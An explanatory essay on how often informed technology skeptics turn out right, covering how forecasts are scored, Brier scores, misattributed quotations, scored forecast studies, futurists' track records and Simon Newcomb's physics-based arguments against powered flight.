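# How often informed technology skeptics turn out right, and what separates them from wrong ones

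## What informed skeptics claim and how a claim is scored

An informed skeptic is someone with relevant knowledge who publicly predicts that a technology will fail, arrive late or matter little. Engineers, scientists, executives and economists have made such predictions about railways, telephones, aircraft, home computers and artificial intelligence, and investors and governments have had to decide how much weight to give them. Popular histories mostly cover the skeptics who were wrong. Finding out how often skeptics are wrong requires establishing what each one claimed and applying a rule for deciding whether the claim came true.

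The word "skeptic" covers several different claims. The strongest is that a law of nature rules a technology out. A weaker one is that nobody knows how to build it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence since 1976, makes this weaker claim about robots that would help old people in and out of bed, wash them and take them to the toilet. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in August 2026 that nobody had yet given a solid demonstration of even one of those tasks.

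Other skeptics accept that a technology can work but have other doubts. Some object to the price, as Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, did in 2007 when he called the iPhone a "$500 subsidized item", a remark quoted in Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions a look back* (2008). Some doubt the date, as Brooks did when he predicted in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Some doubt that people will want the technology. According to a list on a University of Notre Dame website, *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, Time magazine declared in 1966 that remote shopping, "while entirely feasible, will flop". Others expect a technology to arrive and sell but change little. According to the same list, the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than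 the fax machine had.

Different evidence refutes each of these claims. One working machine is enough to refute "impossible". Even many working machines don't refute "too expensive" until someone sells the technology at a price that buyers will pay and that keeps the maker in business. Krugman's claim could be refuted only after a large part of the economy had gone online. A skeptic can therefore be right about one claim and wrong about another. If the quotation is accurate, Time's writers judged feasibility correctly but misjudged demand.

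None of these claims is about danger. Someone who warns that a technology will do harm usually assumes that it will work, often very well. A capability skeptic doubts that a technology will be able to do what its promoters promise, while a risk skeptic doubts that it is as dangerous as others warn. Doubts about capability are easy to confuse with warnings of harm. *A brief history of tech skepticism*, in strategy+business, puts fourteen failed dismissals of inventions, from the locomotive to the iPhone, alongside Plato's account of the complaint that writing would make people forgetful and the Atlantic's 2008 headline "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" The success of writing as a technology doesn't show that the complaint about forgetfulness was wrong, so warnings of harm need to be counted separately.

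### Wording and stated probability

Ballmer's remark shows how much a claim's score can depend on wording. The Notre Dame list prints one sentence of it, in which Ballmer gives the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share. Fortune's fuller version includes a number. Ballmer thought Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of the 1.3 billion phones that people bought, or 26 to 39 million phones, and he said Apple might make a lot of money. A judge can check that number against sales, but a verdict on the single sentence depends on what the judge thinks "significant" means. Even the fuller version has no date, so it is unclear which year's sales to count. Apple's share later rose well above 3 percent, so the claim is wrong if it is read as a long-term forecast.

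In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they wrote down in advance what would count as passing. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness has to match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

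Kapor's side has already lost a shorter version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time. The same researchers later ran fifteen-minute conversations with GPT-5, which judges picked 59 percent of the time, only marginally better than chance, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026). Both experiments were far shorter than the bet's two-hour interviews, so the claim "No computer will pass a Turing test by 2029" is wrong under the five-minute rules and undecided under the rules of the bet. Barnett (2020) put the bet to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI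 complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

Most skeptics give no percentage, and the words they use instead can stand for a wide range of probabilities. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, a set of slides by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, lists the probabilities that people attach to common phrases (Tetlock, 2016). "It might happen" ranges from 9 to 64 percent, and "a real possibility" from 22 to 89 percent. A skeptic who writes that a product "might never reach the market" can claim to have been right whether or not it does.

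### The verdicts, and what a date does to them

In an invented example, an engineer says in 2010 that passenger airships will have "no commercial service by the end of year X". The first paying passengers board in March 2021. The operator loses money on every flight and closes in 2026. Only the horizon, the time between a forecast and the date it refers to, changes in the table below.

| Year X | Verdict | Reason |
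|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Right | There was no service, though even the promoters had promised none so early, so the forecast earns little credit |
| 2020 | Right on the date but wrong on the direction | There was no service, but one opened about ten weeks after the deadline |
| 2021 | Wrong | Service had been running for nine months |
| 2030 | Wrong | Service had existed, even though it was gone by then |

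The score in the last row depends on the word "by". "No commercial service *by* 2030" becomes permanently false when the first paying passenger boards. "No commercial service *in* 2030" would have been right, and it may be closer to what the engineer believed about the economics of airships. A judge working in 2018 has to mark the claim "unresolved" for any of the later dates.

If a skeptic gave a reason, the claim can also be scored as right for the wrong reason. Suppose the engineer chose 2020 and explained that the hulls would tear in strong wind, but the hulls held and a dispute over landing rights caused the delay. The engineer's argument about hulls would mislead anyone who relied on it later, even though the prediction was right.

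Real cases of both mixed verdicts are easy to find. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average judge would have no better than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Skeptics who doubted the date were right, but any who took the missed date as proof that machines would never manage it were wrong, as Jones and Bergen's result shows. In space tourism, Brooks had predicted that paying customers would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. A skeptic who answered that the rockets would not be good enough would have been right about the date but wrong about the reason. Blue Origin, one of the two companies in the business, had a proven vehicle and was planning new launch sites when, in January 2026, it stopped the flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon.

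Brooks has scored his own forecasts in public every year since 2018 and has promised to continue until 2050. He labels forecasts "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime" (not before 2050), and marks each as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The labels are not equally risky, because a "no earlier than" forecast comes out right even if the thing never arrives. For example, Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, are wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". Where he gave both an earliest and a latest year, as with suborbital flights, he could miss in either direction, and he was too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found his forecasts a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had taken him for a pessimist. He also thinks people go wrong by assuming that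 research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

His scorecard also shows the trouble with judging one's own forecasts. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that arrives early but falls somewhat short of what its makers promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but do have remote staff who can tell a confused car what to do. Brooks wants credit for his later dates in such cases. That is defensible, since "driverless" meant no human help when he wrote, but a judge with no stake might well decide otherwise. He also relaxed a definition against his own interest, agreeing to count Waymo-style services toward his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large US cities before 2028. He then marked that forecast correct in August 2026, about sixteen months before the deadline. He is very probably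 right, since Waymo was aiming for ten cities by the end of the year, but strictly the forecast was still unresolved.

### The Brier score

When a forecaster gives percentages, a judge can measure how close they were to the outcomes instead of only marking each forecast right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

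Suppose five new technologies are due by some date and only the fifth arrives. Three people gave probabilities in advance.

| Forecaster | Probabilities of arrival | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "no" | 0% for all five | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 5 | 0.20 |
| Knows only the base rate | 20% for all five | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 | 0.16 |
| Skeptic with insight | 10% for the four failures, 60% for the fifth | (4 × 0.01 + 0.16) ÷ 5 | 0.04 |

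The constant "no" answers "no" to every forecast of a new technology. Here it gets four out of five answers right but has the worst score, because it was certain when it was wrong. The second forecaster knows only the base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. Only the third knew something about the particular technologies, which is the kind of knowledge a skeptic claims to have.

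Overstating one's confidence worsens one's expected score. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and lower scores are better, so the best policy is to state what one believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters who give only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it fool nobody but themselves.

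Brier's own formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores for yes-or-no questions are double those in the table and run from 0 to 2. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the forecasting tournament Tetlock's team competed in used this scale. Readers comparing scores from two studies have to check which version each one used.

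### Collections of failed predictions

Most people encounter technology skeptics through lists of embarrassing quotations. Such lists cannot show how often skeptics are wrong because of selection bias, the distortion that arises when someone picks cases because of how they turned out. A list of ten failed claims could come from a hundred claims of which ninety came true or from a hundred of which only ten did, and a reader could not tell which from the list.

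The strategy+business article relies on this kind of list. It notes that no application had yet brought the metaverse, a shared virtual world, into mass use, then cites the history of failed dismissals as a reason to be fairly hopeful. But that history leaves out skeptics who were right about technologies that disappeared. In 2018, Brooks predicted that no regular hyperloop service, which would carry passengers in pods through tubes, would run between two cities before 2050. The last hyperloop company has since gone out of business, but a correct forecast about a failed technology isn't amusing enough to be quoted in such lists.

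The same bias also affects collections of enthusiasts' forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes forecasts such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. It labels its entries either "falsified" or "open", so it leaves out forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does count successes, and in September 2026 it had one hit among five settled forecasts. However, its editors choose the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. A fair count requires a list of claims fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, as in scored sets of forecasts.

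Many of the famous quotations are also not genuine. In the best known, Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly told President McKinley in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, saw it in a 1985 corporate advertisement and asked the company for its source. The company named two, a 1984 book that cited a 1981 book, which cited nothing (Sass 1989, *A Patently False Patent Myth*). Sass then read Duell's report for 1899, in which Duell asked Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system and gave figures showing that patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899.

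Later researchers traced the story to earlier sources. The sentence appeared in the humor annual Punch's Almanack for 1899, in a joke about a publisher's office. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, follows the legend through versions about unnamed officials, set in 1833, 1883 and 1836, to a 1976 newspaper column that tells the McKinley story but does not yet name Duell. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found an earlier version in an 1883 trade journal, about a patent examiner who resigned because he thought invention was finished and took up portrait painting. Duell himself said in 1902 that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look insignificant.

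The other standard example is the remark that there is "a world market for about five computers", which the lists attribute to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could find it in print no earlier than 1981, in the same book that had printed the patent story without a source. He reports IBM's explanation that the line garbles what Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in April 1953 about a sales trip for a single model, the IBM 701. The company had shown its plans to some twenty firms, expecting five orders, and got 18. IBM had underestimated demand for one expensive machine, and Watson Jr. was reporting the result as good news.

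Shapiro, in *You can quote them*, concludes that spectacularly wrong predictions are "usually apocryphal" and that we like them because they make us feel cleverer than the authorities. Even careful writers can repeat them. An ANZ Bluenotes article on failed forecasts (2017) correctly says there is no evidence for the Duell quotation, but in the next sentence presents IBM's prediction about five computers as genuine.

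## How often skeptics win in scored sets of forecasts

The most direct way to find out how often skeptics are right would be to score a large set of their predictions. Rodney Brooks's scorecard covers only one person. Luke Muehlhauser searched for large scored sets of long-range forecasts on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found only a few, none of them made up of skeptics' predictions. Kott and Perconti reviewed the same small literature in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) and described no such set either. The forecasters in these studies mostly predicted that something would happen.

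Skeptics' success rate can only be estimated from how often forecasts of new technology fail. If 60 of 100 forecasts fail, someone who had doubted all 100 would have been right 60 times. But real skeptics choose what to doubt. Those who doubt the wildest promises should be right more than 60 percent of the time, while those who doubt well-funded projects may be right less often. Nobody knows which kind of skeptic is more common.

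A forecast can also fail in different ways, because the technology may arrive late, early or never. A skeptic who said "never" is right only if it never arrives, while one who said "not by then" is wrong if it arrives early, even though the forecaster missed too. The studies also omit technologies that nobody forecast, along with anyone who dismissed them. Kott and Perconti consider this probably the worst weakness of their own work.

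### Hit rates from 14 to 76 percent

One of the best-known sets comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. The scale runs from 1 ("bingo") through 2 ("okay") and 3 ("not yet") to 5, for forecasts that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking (Muehlhauser 2017). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, because a forecast that five judges rated 2 and three rated 3 would fail even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

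About 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, direct satellite broadcasts and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defense. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, compared with less than about half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend an existing trend.

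A skeptic who answered "no" to all 100 would have been right about 55 times, little better than tossing a coin. Kahn and Wiener wrote that some responsible people would call each innovation highly likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to arrive. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favor, so they must have thought the first 100 likelier still. If they had put 90 percent on each of the 100, their Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.45, the same as for the constant "no." Anyone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. A skeptic with insight would have rated some innovations, such as computers, much likelier than others, such as hibernation.

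In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those with longer horizons did. Fye and colleagues also found that events came early about as often as they came late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when.

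The drop to 14 percent did not recur in a follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the same group of researchers. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30 percent rule to 423 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, 37 percent beyond that, and 36 percent overall. The 128 forecasts about technology did about as well as the rest, which covered population, the economy, energy and other subjects. In the review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser warns against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year, but the 14 percent figure still looks unreliable.

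Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, published between 1991 and 2000 in a news magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and skipped those outside their expertise. The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and networks, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Someone who rejected every forecast would have been right about an eighth of the time on information technologies and about a third of the time on physical ones. Albright had found a similar gap. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for it are far from obvious.

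The standard in this study was easy to meet. A forecast counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had demonstrated a working, tested system, put one on sale or begun to use one, even experimentally. A skeptic who had correctly said that armies would not want the system, or could not afford it in quantity, would still have been scored as wrong. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available", and they published two years before the deadline. Both choices probably lowered the forecasters' score.

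Five of the 81 statements are skeptical, all of them O'Hanlon's. He expected no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, no battery-driven battlefield vehicles, no reduction in tank weight, and networks too weak to send images around the battlefield. The list also includes predictions from Peters and the magazine article that airborne lasers would be able to destroy enemy aircraft. Kott and Perconti give no separate scores for these statements, so the two sides' results cannot be compared. They also decline to rank the forecasters, because O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length and they had ignored that discussion.

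One study did include as many denials as predictions, although its subject was mental health care. According to Kott and Perconti, Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) went back to 18 scenarios from 1981, of which forecasters had said that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts were right. Kott and Perconti do not say how the five errors were split, but at least four of the nine denials must have been correct, and perhaps all nine were. Answering "no" to every scenario would have beaten the forecasters, by 14 to 13, only if all five errors were events that they had wrongly expected. It would have done worse than they did with any other split, so the forecasters probably had some ability to tell which events would happen.

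The table leaves out that study because its events were not all forecasts that something would happen.

| Study | What the forecasts were about | Horizon | Came true | Constant "no" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | about 45% | about 55% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | up to 10 years | 38–39% | 61–62% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 years or more | 14% | 86% |
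| Mullins | Technology, population, economy and others | 10 years or more | 36% | 64% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 years | 76% (average score) | about 24% |

The figures in the last column range from 24 to 86 percent, and some of that range must come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a technology that appeared ten years earlier than forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti counted it as a full success. Quoting any one of these figures as the rate at which skeptics are right would be a mistake.

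### What the constant "no" proves

The 14 percent success rate is the most favorable to skeptics. If 14 of every 100 forecasts succeed, a skeptic who always says "no" is right 86 times and has a Brier score of 0.14. Someone who said 14 percent every time would score a better 0.12 (0.14 × 0.86² + 0.86 × 0.14²). A skeptic can thus be right 86 percent of the time and still do worse than someone who knows the overall success rate but nothing about any particular technology.

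Suppose a better skeptic gives ten of the 100 forecasts a 70 percent chance each and the other 90 an 8 percent chance each, and seven forecasts in each group succeed. The Brier score falls to about 0.09. But if a judge counts anything above 50 percent as a "yes", the number of right answers rises only from 86 to 90. When most forecasts fail, counting right answers barely distinguishes a skeptic who understands the technologies from one who rejects everything.

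The 86 percent also does not match any claim a skeptic would make. Fye and colleagues' failures include technologies that came well before the predicted date, which would prove a skeptic wrong. Their rule could also count a technology due in 2010 as a hit if it arrived in 2013, although a skeptic who had said "not by 2010" would have been right.

Mullins's figures allow a rough test of the stronger claim that a forecast will never come true. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 came true within the permitted period. Another 84, about three in ten of those that failed, came true earlier or later, bringing the total to 236. Someone who had said "never" to every forecast would therefore have been right at most 187 times, or 44 percent, compared with 64 percent for someone who had said only that each would miss its date.

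Experts were sometimes too cautious about dates. Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's set came from a 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute. Nineteen of the 58 came true, and the median one came true six years early. The scoring may account for part of this, since a few of the report's forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Still, assuming that technology always takes longer than experts say would have been a poor guide to the report's forecasts that came true.

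### Why old forecasts teach so little

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser hoped to learn from past forecasts how far to trust long-range ones. He concluded that little can be learned from them, and most of his reasons apply equally to skeptics.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no measure of reliability. A skeptical forecast from 1983 said that large corporate farms run for absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of farms by 2000. "Significant" is as vague here as in Steve Ballmer's remark about the iPhone's market share. Exact forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one had no count that started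 at 14.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a judge cannot tell how confident they were in the forecasts they got wrong. Few had much reason to be careful, since Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent forecasting exercises, or their funders, ever checked the results.

The lack of a baseline is the most damaging gap for judging skeptics. A skeptic can earn a high score by denying only absurd claims, just as a forecaster can by predicting only obvious developments. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple poll of educated people from the same year, or with a straight-line extension of past trends, but these comparisons are rarely available. Mullins did construct a baseline, a random guess that would succeed 21 percent of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat it, even though the expert forecasts succeeded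 only 17 percent of the time. The test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so a method that passed had not been shown to be better. Muehlhauser also does not find the baseline itself convincing.

It is also hard to say why one group of forecasts did better than another. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49 percent of the time, nearly three times the rate for expert opinion. Because no one assigned forecasters to methods at random, this might mean that trends are a better guide than experts, or that people with trend data ask easier questions. Even a clear result might not apply to other questions or to forecasters with different training.

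### Futurists and a man who bets against bold claims

Two reviews of individual forecasters reached opposite conclusions. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) responds to doubts that anyone, including Karnofsky in his arguments about advanced AI, could say much about the distant future. Karnofsky asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Arb used only their nonfiction. The three were famous for their stories, so they weren't selected because their predictions had come true. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, though Clarke's correct ones were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35 percent right.

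Dan Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Many had made predictions too vague or too far off to score. Luu scored Patrick Dixon at 10 percent, Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86 percent, citing the same Wikipedia list of his predictions that Luu graded.

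How often a blanket skeptic is right depends heavily on whose forecasts they reject. A skeptic who rejected all of Kurzweil's predictions would have been right 93 percent of the time by Luu's grading, compared with about half the time for one who rejected all of Asimov's, by Arb's grading.

Karnofsky and Luu were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and concluded that it is not because forecasters got a fair number of hard questions right. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score and that others could read the results differently. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust, so he also looked at the reasoning. Dixon, for example, wrote in 1998 that people who were serious about protecting their data would back it up online. He was right, but his reason was that a backup would take thousands of floppy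 disks, which overlooked the tapes and larger removable disks that people were already using. Checking the reasoning, as Luu did, seems a better way to predict whether a forecaster will be right again, though it relies more on the grader's judgment.

Grading is uncertain even with a fixed rubric. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model extract Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article and score them on Arb's three-point scale. The model and Arb's human graders both scored ten of the same predictions and agreed on seven. Ten is a small sample, but disagreement this frequent could change a forecaster's hit rate substantially.

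Heinlein's list includes a few skeptical predictions, and they show that a correct one can deserve little credit. He said there would be no time travel, which Karnofsky thinks was too obvious to count for much. He also wrote that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. This impressed Karnofsky until he found that Heinlein had also predicted that the common cold would be conquered, along with cancer and tooth decay. Heinlein's forecasts that war would continue and that humanity would survive deserve more credit, if Karnofsky is right that many people at the time expected otherwise.

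The closest either review comes to a scored skeptic is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan waits for someone to make a strong and unrealistic claim and then bets against it, usually at even odds. He has had some luck. One of his bets, made in 2008, was that the European Union would keep all its large members through the end of 2019, and Britain left on the last day of January 2020. His bets also cover many subjects besides technology. But a bet provides a baseline that the historical studies lack, because a person who accepts even odds presumably thinks the chance of winning is at least 50 percent. Caplan's record is therefore better evidence of judgment than 23 correct predictions that no one will invent time travel. Luu points out that Caplan's method cannot predict a big change before that change has become very likely.

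### Expertise and styles of thinking

Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing his questions in advance. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists about matters such as whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. The answers covered every possibility and did not overlap, so Tetlock knew how accurate random guessing would be. He found that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. This gives some reason to doubt that expertise makes informed skeptics more accurate, although the questions were about politics and economics, not technology.

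Style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who combine many partial explanations "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties.

It is less clear how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. Tetlock has said that his experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out. According to the review for Open Philanthropy, the decline was smaller than this suggests, and few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when the book appeared. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, the people with the best measured records, were still well above chance at that distance, and some superforecasters later answered questions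 about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. However, most of the Good Judgment Project's questions ran for only one to six months, while technologies can take decades to develop.

Luu did most of his grading before reading other people's evaluations, and he largely agreed with Tetlock about what works. The futurists with poor records applied a favorite idea to every subject. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. Kurzweil had exaggerated the trend and then assumed that it would speed up, whereas Kahn and Wiener had done well on computers by extending a real trend. A skeptic who had checked Kurzweil's figure could have rejected his forecast without any general theory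 of technology. But skeptics have favorite ideas too, such as "new technology always comes late", and Tetlock's results give no reason to expect that a pessimist who relies on one big idea will do better than an optimist who does the same.

Luu's findings on expertise differ somewhat from Tetlock's. The accurate predictors in Luu's review knew their subjects in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, including some that change would be slower than many people expected. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software and might matter more than any operating system. Luu chose these people because he remembered them doing well, so selection bias may account for some of the contrast with the futurists. Inside knowledge alone was not enough. By Luu's account, Ballmer misjudged the iPhone despite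 having information as good as Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier.

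## Arguments from physical law: flight, rockets, atomic energy and beam weapons

Some skeptics use a physical law to derive a limit on what any device could do, then argue that a technology is impossible because it would have to exceed that limit. This kind of skepticism has produced some of the most famous mistakes, although it ought to be the most reliable, because no amount of money or ingenuity will help if every step of the argument holds.

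In those mistakes the law itself was usually correct. The errors came in using it to calculate a number, which requires assumptions about what the device is made of, what drives it and what it has to carry. A limit of law holds for every possible design, as conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines, while a limit of design holds only for the designs, materials or methods the skeptic had in mind. For example, "No engine can lift a man" might be true of steam engines but false of gasoline ones.

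### Newcomb, Kelvin and Wright on flight

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made the most detailed of the well-known cases against the flying machine. His *Is the Airship Coming?* appeared in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. He published a second article in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, and reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

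Newcomb relied on the square-cube law. If a builder doubles every dimension of a machine, its wing area rises fourfold but its volume, and therefore its weight, rises eightfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb thought a larger engine would not make up the difference, because doubling its size would give less than eight times the horsepower. He concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. In 1901 he expected that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought lifting a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

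The arithmetic is right, but whether it sets a maximum size depends on the equation for lift:

*L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed of the machine through it, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Newcomb's comparison changes *S* but keeps *v* constant. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can fly if it goes 41 percent faster, which doubles *v*². Newcomb knew this, and explained in the 1903 article that a tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second.

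Flying faster takes more power, since the power needed equals drag times speed. If the doubled machine has the same ratio of lift to drag, it has eight times the drag and needs about eleven times the power, or 41 percent more power per pound for each doubling. The square-cube law therefore limits size, but the limit depends on how much power an engine delivers for its weight.

That limit was severe with steam. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, built a steam-driven machine that rose from its rails, and Newcomb took Maxim's failure to follow it up as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Evans describes Maxim's own account in *Not even wrong*. Maxim said he had solved everything except the engine. He could not build a steam engine with enough power for its weight, a problem the internal combustion engine later solved.

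Newcomb considered only steam and electricity, although Alberto Santos-Dumont was already flying airships with gasoline motors (Octave Chanute, Popular Science Monthly, 1904). The Wrights built a gasoline engine of about 12 horsepower. Their 1903 machine weighed roughly 340 kilograms with its pilot and had 47 square meters of wing. At an airspeed of 14 meters per second, it needed a lift coefficient *C* of about 0.6, which a gently curved wing can provide.

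Newcomb also assumed that flight would require a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminum sheet that size would have weighed about 1.1 tons, close to his limit, but it would have flopped. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden ribs and joined an upper and a lower wing with struts and wires, like the truss of a bridge. The shape of the whole frame made it stiff, so they did not need a rigid sheet.

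Alexander Graham Bell had already told Newcomb that a machine could get around the square-cube law if its form were changed so that it worked like many small machines joined together. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said his law applied only to machines of different sizes built on the same model, which by his own account made it a limit of design. He never ruled out Bell's alternative and only asked how anyone would combine the forces of so many small machines. Yet he ended the article by declaring that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry men long distances through the air, and that the demonstration was as complete as any in physics could be.

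He also thought that a pilot could not stop safely and that any engine failure would be fatal. But a machine with large wings can fly slowly enough to land, and one whose engine has stopped can keep up its speed by losing height. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896.

Because Newcomb wrote "long distances", the Wrights' best flight of 1903, at 852 feet, did not strictly refute him. Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York did refute him, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of the "demonstration". Newcomb had become more cautious after the Wrights flew. In the 1903 wording given by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that would let people fly between continents. In the 1906 reprint, he called this only "not impossible".

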